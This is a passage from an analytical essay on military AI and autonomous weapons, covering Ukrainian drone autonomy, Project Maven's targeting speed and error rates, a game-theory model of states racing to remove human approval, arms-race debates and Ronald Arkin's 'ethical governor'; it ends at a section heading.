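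The reported gains are large, but their size depends on the hit rate without the software. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent under manual control to 70 to 80 per cent. A unit would therefore need, on average, five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. However, according to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units were hitting with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and that only new pilots had rates as low as 10 per cent. The official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI. The software multiplies hits by 3.5 to 8 on the CSIS figures, but by 1.6 to 2.7 on the official's figures for most units.

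CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with the companies that make the technology, who have reason to be enthusiastic. It also notes that forces may expect a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at an exact point. A hit rate measures how often a drone reached what the pilot had marked, even if the pilot had marked the wrong vehicle.

Adoption began slowly. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described the Ukrainian and Russian armies as still adding limited functions to their drones. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were flying a single company's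 autonomous drone and Russia was also using AI-enabled drones. A month earlier, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or constant contact"), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, had reported that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. People still made the decision to attack when CSIS carried out its study.

Ukrainian forces can also avoid jamming without using AI. Some of their drones unwind a thin optical cable behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and can snag, but the pilot can see through the drone's camera until the last moment and turn it away if, for example, a child is near the target. A pilot cannot do this once a drone has lost its link.

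Jamming therefore makes autonomy attractive but not unavoidable, at least on land. Manson notes that a cable would be little use to a drone launched from a ship across open sea, and American planners thinking about a war over Taiwan have turned to drones that can find and attack ships by themselves.

### Soldiers who do not fire

Full inboxes and broken radio links are faults of organisation and equipment, whereas the complaint about reluctance concerns soldiers themselves. That complaint is well known partly because of one man's figures.

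S.L.A. Marshall was a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that no more than 15 per cent of the men in an average infantry company fired at the enemy during an engagement, and no more than about 25 per cent in the best companies. He said he had learned this from group interviews with some 400 companies soon after they had fought. Marshall did not think most of the others were cowards, since they stayed at their posts. He believed that an ordinary man had absorbed a resistance to killing so deep that he might not know he had it, and would avoid killing if he could.

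The claim mattered to the army because it seemed to offer a way to increase firepower without recruiting more men. If 15 men in a company of 100 fire, persuading another 40 to do so more than triples the company's firepower.

Historians have since found little to support the number. In a 1988 article, *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Roger Spiller could not find the data behind it. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no tallies of who had fired, and John Westover, an assistant who usually attended the interviews, did not remember Marshall ever asking the question. Marshall had also written that interviewing a single company could take up to three days. Spiller worked out that interviewing 400 companies would have kept him busy until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. Robert Engen's *Canadians Under Fire* (2009) examines questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers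 filled in during the war. It reports that the officers did not describe a general failure to shoot, and that some complained of men shooting too much.

This does not prove that everyone fired. But even an accurate count of the men who held fire would not show how many were unwilling to kill, because they may have been pinned down, unable to see an enemy, short of ammunition or afraid of giving away their position.

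Armies changed their training anyway. Recruits had traditionally learned to shoot at round bullseyes at known distances. In the 1950s the US Army introduced a course called Trainfire, with man-shaped targets that sprang up without warning and dropped when hit, so that firing at a human outline became a habit. In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a former army officer, says that 55 per cent of infantrymen fired in Korea and 90 to 95 per cent in Vietnam, and he credits the training for the increase. But the Korean figure also comes from Marshall, and if his estimate for the Second World War is wrong, nobody knows how large the rise was or whether there was one.

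Reluctance to kill is the least well documented of the four pressures. Ukrainian officers who want machines to replace soldiers give CSIS other reasons, namely that Russia has more people and that soldiers suffer from fatigue and stress. Still, a commander who accepts Marshall's account has an obvious motive to automate, because training can lower a soldier's resistance to firing but may not remove it.

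### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Maven shows how much time software can save. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, while the cell had relied on more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison covers output, not mistakes, but even a much smaller saving would be striking. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), the head of the agency that then ran part of Maven also reported substantially shorter targeting times in exercises.

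Real operations followed the same trend. According to Kraus's account of Manson's book, after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 the corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. An intelligence official told Manson that large language models, which can summarise reports and look for patterns among thousands of detections, add a fivefold increase in speed to the tenfold increase from computer vision. If both gains carried through to the end of the process, a force that once managed about 100 targets a day could manage 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with language models as well.

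AI also saves time in defense. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, said AI had cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that this made American crews safer.

Human review does not speed up in the same way. If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day to divide among however many targets the software proposes.

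| Targets a day | Time for one reviewer to check each target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 500 | 28.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 36 seconds |

These are upper limits because they assume that reviewers take no breaks, do nothing else and never check each other's work. If two people had to agree on every target, the time per target at 5,000 a day would fall to 1.4 minutes. Giving each of those 5,000 targets half an hour would take about 210 reviewers, which would cancel part of the saving in staff.

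John Arquilla, a defence analyst, writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that the US Air Force and Army both hope to reach 1,000 targets an hour. He puts the average in the opening weeks of the campaign against Iran at around 500 a day, or just under three minutes for each. That time assumes a single person checked the targets one after another, around the clock. Twenty people checking at once would have had nearly an hour for each target, so the true figure depends heavily on how many reviewers there were.

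Maven doesn't force commanders to use the time it saves for more strikes. The same 20 people could instead look at 100 targets a day for more than two hours each. But fast strikes use up targets, and headquarters then want new ones. In *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, told The National that the faster tempo was putting commanders under pressure "to create targets more quickly".

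### Does speed win wars?

The Iran war is the largest test so far of the belief that slowness is a weakness. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Cooper said they had achieved their military objectives in that time by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers dared to enter the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks the software produced many targets, as its users asked, but could not have been expected to determine whether hitting them would make Iran accept terms. Arquilla also blames the choice of strategic bombing, which he argues has failed once again, with or without AI.

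Finding targets faster also stops helping once a force runs out of targets worth hitting or bombs to drop on them. After the first day, the Americans averaged about 320 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate. In July, O'Connor reports, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. At 5,000 a day, a force would get through 13,000 targets in under three days. As good targets run out, a commander who measures progress in strikes may be tempted to accept weaker ones.

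Manson cites Russia, which in 2022 had not properly assessed how hard Ukrainians would fight. A faster targeting cycle would not have corrected that mistake. She also warns more broadly that those who start wars they expect to be short often end up in longer ones.

The objection has limits. The Iran war might have gone worse for the United States at a slower pace, and nobody can rerun it to find out. Speed can also be useful in a war with a disappointing outcome. The aircrews who received their warnings in seconds were better off whatever happened at Hormuz, and shooting down a missile in time saves the ship.

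How much speed matters depends on how soon the chance to act will disappear. That chance lasts seconds with an incoming missile and perhaps ten minutes with a mobile launcher, so in either case a slow decision may have the same effect as no decision. A headquarters or depot that has stood in the same place for years will usually still be there after someone has checked a recent satellite image. The school in Minab that American forces struck on the first day of the war would also still have been there after such a check.

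## Does this belief drive states to compete?

A commander can usually take the time to check a fixed target, but a government deciding whether to automate its forces may feel it has less time, because a rival could be automating too. Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and the Terminators could decide faster, "even if they're bad". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) treats this question as a classic security dilemma.

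Work's question applies even if machines are no more accurate than people. A rival's machines could hit more wrong targets than American soldiers do and still react fast enough to win. To feel pressure to automate, a state only has to believe that people are slow and that the other side will let machines act without waiting for them.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in a 1978 article, arguing that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Two neighbours who want only to be left alone can therefore both end up heavily armed. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and the first state ends up no safer than before, or facing a worse kind of war.

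Scharre gives poison gas in the First World War as an example. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas. Both sides then used it, and their soldiers suffered more without either army gaining much.

Automation could go the same way. If both sides speed up, neither gains a speed advantage, but both may lose some control over the fighting. In financial markets, trading programs that act in milliseconds have similarly contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move sharply before anyone can intervene. Regulators now halt trading when a price moves too quickly. In an article listed by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, Scharre warned of a "flash war" and noted that battlefields have no equivalent to these trading halts.

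Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, because a state could then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. It is very hard to tell from outside whether a weapon needs human approval to fire. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that adding autonomy to a weapon "comes down to software". Two drones of the same model, with the same camera and missile, would look identical in a satellite photograph even if only one waited for a person's order. The Phalanx gun that the crew of the USS Stark left on standby in 1987 would have looked much the same to an enemy if they had set it to automatic.

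Nuclear weapons have been easier for arms-control inspectors to monitor because they require unusual materials and equipment, such as ores and centrifuges. By contrast, Altmann and Sauer note that the parts for autonomy are ordinary commercial goods. By 2017, the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Even an inspector who was allowed to read a weapon's software could not know what its engineers would install the next day. A government might also sincerely require human approval in peacetime and drop the requirement as soon as a war began.

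### A game with two states

A simple game shows how this uncertainty can push two states towards automation. Each state either keeps human approval for attacks or automates it. Each cell of the table lists State A's payoff first and State B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
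| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Automating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both automate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose the machine makes mistakes, such as shooting down an airliner or firing on its owner's troops, and these reduce the payoff from automating alone from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps human approval, A does better to keep it too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If B automates, A still does better to automate, getting 2 instead of 1. The game now has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual automation, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

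A does not need to be certain about B. Let *q* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B automates. A's expected payoff is then

- 3(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3 − 2*q* from keeping human approval, and
- 2.5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 2.5 − 0.5*q* from automating.

Keeping human approval is better when *q* is below one third, so a state in this position can hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival is doing the same. That confidence is hard to reach when the evidence is a line of software that outsiders cannot read.

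The change from 4 to 2.5 assumes that errors reduce the advantage over a slower rival but do not affect the need to keep up with a fast one. If errors lowered the automating state's payoff by 1.5 in both situations, it would get 2.5 if it automated alone and 0.5 if both states automated. Keeping human approval would then be better whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

Beliefs about people can also push states to automate, even if nothing about the machine changes. Suppose officers conclude that their own approvers are so slow and error-prone that mutual human approval is worth only 2.4 to them. Automating alone, at 2.5, is then worth more again, and automating becomes the better move whatever the other state does.

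The two states may also disagree about the value of automating alone. If A thinks it is worth 4, A will automate. B may think it is worth only 2.5 and prefer mutual restraint, but once A automates, B's best reply is to automate too. One government's confidence in machines, even if mistaken, is therefore enough to lower both states' payoffs from 3 to 2.

Such confidence may well be mistaken at first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that users often overrate a technology early in its life and stop looking for its errors. Later they may underrate it, even after it has improved. Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear systems, but the pattern fits the game. During a period of hype, states may act as if automating alone were worth 4 when it is worth 2.5.

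States deal with each other over many years, which can make restraint easier. Suppose the original payoffs apply every year, and each state values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. Keeping human approval for ever is worth 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 to each. A state that secretly automates gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and automates as well, and 2 a year after that. Cheating is worth about 29.4 if the rival takes six years to find out, which is less than restraint, and about 30.4 if it takes seven, which is more. Restraint can survive in this version of the game only if the rival discovers cheating soon enough, and a change of software might stay hidden until a war.

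The game treats human approval as all or nothing. Real militaries can automate the search for targets and leave the decision to fire with a person, so the choice is less stark than in the table. The game also cannot show what governments believe. The best evidence of that is what they write and say.

### What American officials have written

The idea that machines should replace limited human minds is older than the current rivalry with China. Altmann and Sauer quote the Pentagon's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Roadmap*, which set the "ultimate goal" of replacing operators with machines of equal or superior thinking speed, memory and trained responses. The planners listed reliably hitting the right objective among the main unsolved technical problems. They evidently thought machines could outdo people at speed and memory, and knew that identifying targets was harder.

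In 2007 the United States was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan who had nothing comparable, so fear of an automated enemy can hardly have been the main reason for the goal. Work discussed a rival later, in March 2016. He said that the United States would not let a machine make lethal decisions, except where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate such decisions, and that Americans would have to decide how to compete.

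In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon that uses the language of racing throughout (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not do quite what people intend. In the terms of the game, he judged that being left behind would do more harm than the machine's errors. He also ordered that the newest commercial models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain.

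Hegseth's memo is strong evidence that American leaders think they are in a competition, but weaker evidence that human error in targeting is the reason. In the public text, he never mentions soldiers who misidentify targets or hesitate to fire. The delays he criticizes are mostly administrative, in contracting, hiring, data sharing, security approvals and testing. The memo also has classified annexes, so the public part may not contain the whole argument.

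Hegseth's impatience with testing could still affect targeting, because an armed force learns from testing how often its machines are wrong. A government that shortens the tests may never learn whether automating is worth 4 or 2.5.

Other officials say similar things about AI in general. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance as fearing that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

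The Autonomous Warfare Command fits the same pattern. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and explained, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Associated Press, *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*, 2026). He said Ukraine showed the need for a system that can adapt. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the aim as fixing a weapons-buying system that cannot keep pace with technology. On another occasion, Hegseth was asked whether the Pentagon should equip its people with AI or replace them with autonomous systems, and he answered that "it has to be both" (GovCIO, *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*).

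The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The Pentagon wants it in place by 1 October 2027 (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026), but Congress must approve it first (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). Each of the armed services would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, expects a long process for all of Hegseth's new initiatives (*Reshaping Defense*, 2026).

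Not every decision fits this pattern. The Associated Press reports that the Army recently ordered a unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to return to being ordinary infantry, and that members of Congress from both parties asked why. A government that strongly feared a rival's drones would be unlikely to do this deliberately, but the order could have been a bureaucratic mistake.

### China and Russia

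Chinese officers write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is built into sensors, headquarters and weapons, much as computer networks were in the previous stage. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Scharre reports that some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", after which combat will move too fast for people to direct. This is close to what Work worries about on the American side.

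The Chinese armed forces also criticise their own commanders with unusual frankness. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, collected examples in a 2019 essay for the website War on the Rocks. One common formula, the "five incapables", is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected.

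The slogan is weak evidence that China is automating to remove human error from targeting. It concerns the competence of commanders and contains nothing about mistaking civilians for fighters or refusing to shoot. Software that interprets a situation and proposes a course of action would appeal to an army with such commanders, but Blasko shows that the usual remedy is more training and education. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its view of its officers comes largely from exercises.

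For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the Chinese writers also doubted the machines, worrying that AI systems were not yet trustworthy and that China's armed forces lacked the data, sensors and networks to support them. If these writers reflect official thinking, Beijing may be less sure of the benefits of automation than Washington fears. American officials who read only the confident Chinese articles could overestimate *q*.

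For Russia, people usually quote Vladimir Putin, who told schoolchildren in 2017 that AI was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it would rule the world. Horowitz has cited the remark as a sign of the times, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. But Putin was talking about technology and power in general, and his remark fits a wish for national prestige at least as well as it fits a theory about soldiers' mistakes.

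Russian diplomats have come much closer to making this argument. In papers for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, they have claimed that such weapons could reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental and physical state, and moral, religious or ethical attitudes. A government is thus openly treating both misidentification and reluctance as human failings that a machine could remove. But the diplomats were arguing against new legal limits, so they had reason to stress any humanitarian benefit, and their papers are not evidence of why Russian commanders buy particular weapons.

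Horowitz describes an older system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, whose designers were worried that an attack would kill the country's leaders rather than that the leaders would hesitate. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear response even if they were dead. On most accounts, if Perimeter detected an attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send the order by rocket. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

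### Other reasons to automate

A state that is short of soldiers may want autonomous weapons even if it doesn't believe that people are bad at targeting. South Korea's defence ministry reported in 2025 that its forces had shrunk by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000, as the number of young men fell. This shortage would give the country a reason to automate even if its rival, North Korea, did nothing new.

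People are also expensive, and Altmann and Sauer see autonomous weapons as the latest step in a long effort to replace labour with machines in dull, dirty and dangerous jobs. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones that made decisions collectively. Flying them by remote control would have taken 103 pilots. Cost now matters in air defence as well, since American forces have used hundreds of expensive interceptors against Iranian missiles and cheap drones. Jamming is another reason to automate, as drone pilots in Ukraine have found.

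The influence of industry and prestige is harder to measure. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey are among the leaders of Project Meridian, Hegseth's study of future warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in what the study recommends. But *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that the leading AI companies are chasing revenue and market share and do not build weapons. Their competition would continue even if every army lost interest in AI.

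These motives lead officials to buy the same systems but use them differently. Officials who mainly wanted to fix one problem would probably automate the part of the work where it arises.

| Main motive | What a state would automate first | Could a person still approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Watching, driving and flying | Yes, if one person can handle several machines |
| Jamming | The last stretch of flight | Yes, but only before the link breaks |
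| Misidentification | Checks and warnings | Yes |
| Slow approval | The approval itself | No, though someone might have a veto |
| Reluctance to fire | The moment of firing | Only someone further from the target |
| Sales or prestige | Whatever sells or impresses | It depends on the product |

Most systems that armed forces have publicly adopted belong in the upper half of the table. Ukraine's guided drones fly the last stretch after a pilot has chosen the target, and Maven finds possible targets for people to consider. Missile defence is the main exception, because human approval itself takes too long.

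American and Chinese writers publicly cite slowness more often than any other human weakness. They cite misidentification less often, and reluctance to kill hardly appears outside the Russian papers. Officers may say more in private, since a government that complained openly about its soldiers' consciences would invite criticism. The public record still supports the modest claim that belief in human slowness helps drive competition, alongside several motives that have little to do with human failings.

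The security dilemma remains even when states act on the other motives. A country that builds a self-guiding drone because it has too few pilots still owns a weapon that could attack without human approval. Its neighbours cannot see why it built the drone, so they may prepare for the worst use of it.

### Is it an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons are bound to start an arms race. They expect the danger to be greatest when a new technology promises a clear military advantage and seems nearly ready. Each side then watches the other, guesses at what it cannot see, and hurries to keep up. The weapons may be in service before diplomats have drafted an agreement. Because the parts are cheap and sold commercially, smaller states and perhaps armed groups could join the race with cruder versions.

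*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman, Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that if machines replace soldiers, a government can go to war with fewer of its own people dying, so voters may object less. Wars between major powers could then become easier to start. The paper recommends a significant human presence on the battlefield to keep the human cost visible. It also cites target dates of 2028 to 2030 for China and Russia to begin large-scale automation of their forces, with the United States starting earlier, though armed forces often miss such targets.

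Scharre accepts most of the dangers but does not call the competition an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that an army that adopts it is not necessarily racing anyone. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

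When Scharre applied the test, one estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He later told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent. He also described the contest with China as an "adoption competition" over which country's organisations could make better use of the technology.

The figures for 2026 are much larger. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon has sought to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, with a request for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. At 5 per cent a year, spending would take more than 22 years to triple. The request weakens Scharre's argument from small budgets, but it isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon has not yet received the money and the $74 billion covers far more than AI. Wallace also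 compared total military spending in at least two countries. China does not publish a comparable figure for autonomous weapons, so nobody outside its government can complete the test.

However large the spending increase, it would not count as an arms race with China under Wallace's definition if Congress approves the money mainly because of lessons from Ukraine and Iran, or because companies lobby for it.

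Scharre worries more about haste. An armed force that fears losing a race may field a system before testing it properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over completing the tests. No foreign rival was building an Osprey, so the case also shows that armed forces can cut corners for domestic reasons alone.

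Horowitz gives reasons to expect more caution than the arms-race thesis implies. He writes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and that leaders who see the risks of AI may decide to rely on people for the most dangerous tasks. In an earlier talk, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examined autonomous weapons in terms of their greater speed and reduced human control. A commander has reason to want the speed but fear having less control. NTI reports his warning that fighting at machine speed could lead to a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

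Even Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that militaries have an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions, because autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could stop them. This is the reduced payoff of 2.5 in practice, since a weapon that may kill its owner's troops is worth less to the owner.

A near miss in 2026 shows how such errors might affect rivals, though it involved an analyst using AI, not an autonomous weapon. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. One source told CNN that the incident had almost started a war. It is unclear how the analyst used AI, so the software may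 be only partly to blame.

Hegseth announced the new command twelve days after CNN published the story on 18 September. The announcement must have been planned for some time, so the timing proves little, but the incident did not lead him to postpone it. The kind of caution Horowitz expects requires leaders to treat a machine's mistakes as evidence about its value. They may instead treat each mistake as a fault to fix as they build a faster system.

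A state may also accept more risk from automation if it feels unsafe without it. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident they could strike back after an attack. If the same is true of conventional forces, states that expect to lose a slower war will be the most tempted to remove human approval. Their rivals could reduce that temptation by threatening them less, but a stronger state that automates for its own safety would increase it.

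## Do machines make fewer targeting errors than people?

A state that automates its targeting takes a risk because it cannot be sure how often its machines will be wrong. The public evidence does not support the confidence of one Project Maven team member, whom Kraus quotes as saying, "The machine can't be worse than a human." He had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, and he told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

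### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the most detailed case for machines. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, which is a lower standard than never making mistakes.

His argument is largely that a robot need not protect itself. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint and does not slow down. A soldier who waits to see whether the driver is confused or carrying a bomb may be killed. A robot can wait, and if the driver has a bomb, the army may lose only a machine. In the model of the commander deciding whether to fire, the danger to the soldier's life raises *B*, the value of stopping a real bomber. If *B* rises from 1 to 9 while *C*, the harm of killing an innocent driver, stays at 9, the confidence needed to fire falls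 from 90 per cent to 50 per cent.

This advantage is smaller than it seems, because many of the people who attack targets are already out of danger. The strike cell in Qatar that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car through Kabul was in no danger, but its members feared for the soldiers at the airport. A robot at a checkpoint would usually have people behind it too, and its programmers would have to include their lives in *B*.

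Arkin also expects robots to be free of panic, anger and the desire for revenge. He cites the MHAT IV survey of American troops in Iraq and the scenario fulfillment on the Vincennes. He thinks robots will be able to combine data from more sensors than a person can, and do it faster. He also suggests that a robot in a squad could report crimes that soldiers would cover up for one another. The robot would not need to carry a weapon to do this.

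### The ethical governor

Arkin designed software to make a robot obey the law and called it an ethical governor. He took the name from the device James Watt fitted to steam engines, which cut the steam when the engine ran too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

1. The robot's planning software proposes to fire at something.
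2. The governor turns the sensor readings, the robot's position and its orders into statements, such as "this is an armoured vehicle" or "there is a mosque within 100 metres".
3. It compares these statements with a stored list of prohibitions, which people have drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an order that positively requires the attack. If it finds none, it blocks the attack, so the robot holds fire by default.
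5. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and aim point, and compares this with the military importance that people have assigned to the target. It picks the least harmful option that would still work, or blocks the attack if every option would do too much harm.
6. It then permits the robot to fire. A human operator can overrule the governor, but has to accept responsibility for doing so.

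In one of Arkin's test cases, from Afghanistan in 2006, an American drone filmed a large group of men standing in rows at a funeral. The military took them for Taliban fighters but held fire because they were in a cemetery. Arkin's governor would also have held fire, at step 3.

Steps 3 to 6 are mostly bookkeeping, which computers do well. Step 3 is the kind of check that the gunship crew at Kunduz lacked. Step 5 is harder, since a person must decide in advance how much civilian harm to accept for each kind of target. All four steps depend on step 2. If the software describes a school bus as a troop carrier, the bus will pass each later check, and the governor will follow its rules and approve the attack.

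### How well Maven recognises things

Most of the public evidence about step 2 comes from Maven. Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

The software was much faster than a human analyst in at least one test. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. The people watching the Kabul compound needed this kind of help. But according to the review, early algorithms also labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people and rocks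 for buildings.

Performance varied greatly with the scenery. According to the same review, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or detect that a tank had lost its turret, and Manson told The Wire China that their detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the models, and the scores then began to recover.

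Retraining took time, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI mainly for speed. Fast strikes may matter most in the opening days of a war, when the software has been trained on the fewest pictures of the enemy in that landscape and season. Since 2023, the Pentagon has been collecting images of Chinese ships to prepare for a war over Taiwan. Its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, at least sometimes, but on a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can still disrupt the tracking. Automatic target recognition on board drones "has not been successful", Manson told Bateman. Some planners would accept more mistakes at sea because they assume civilian ships would have had time to leave.

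An inaccurate machine is easier to manage if it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Air Force Times quoted him as saying. Simpson blamed the training data. A commander who attacked whenever the program reported 90 per cent confidence would have been wrong about three times out of four.

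Most of these scores describe software from between 2017 and 2024. Image recognition has improved since then, so Maven may now do much better than 60 per cent, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer test against people. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also objected that the comparison was unfair to the software, which could search vast areas that no analyst would look at and pass anything interesting to a person to check.

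A target can be correctly identified and still be unlawful to attack. Maven's scores measure whether it can tell a lorry from a rock, not whether the people in the lorry are fighters. In October 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives the account of a survivor named Barakat, who said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and that detection led to an attack on three civilians.

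### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

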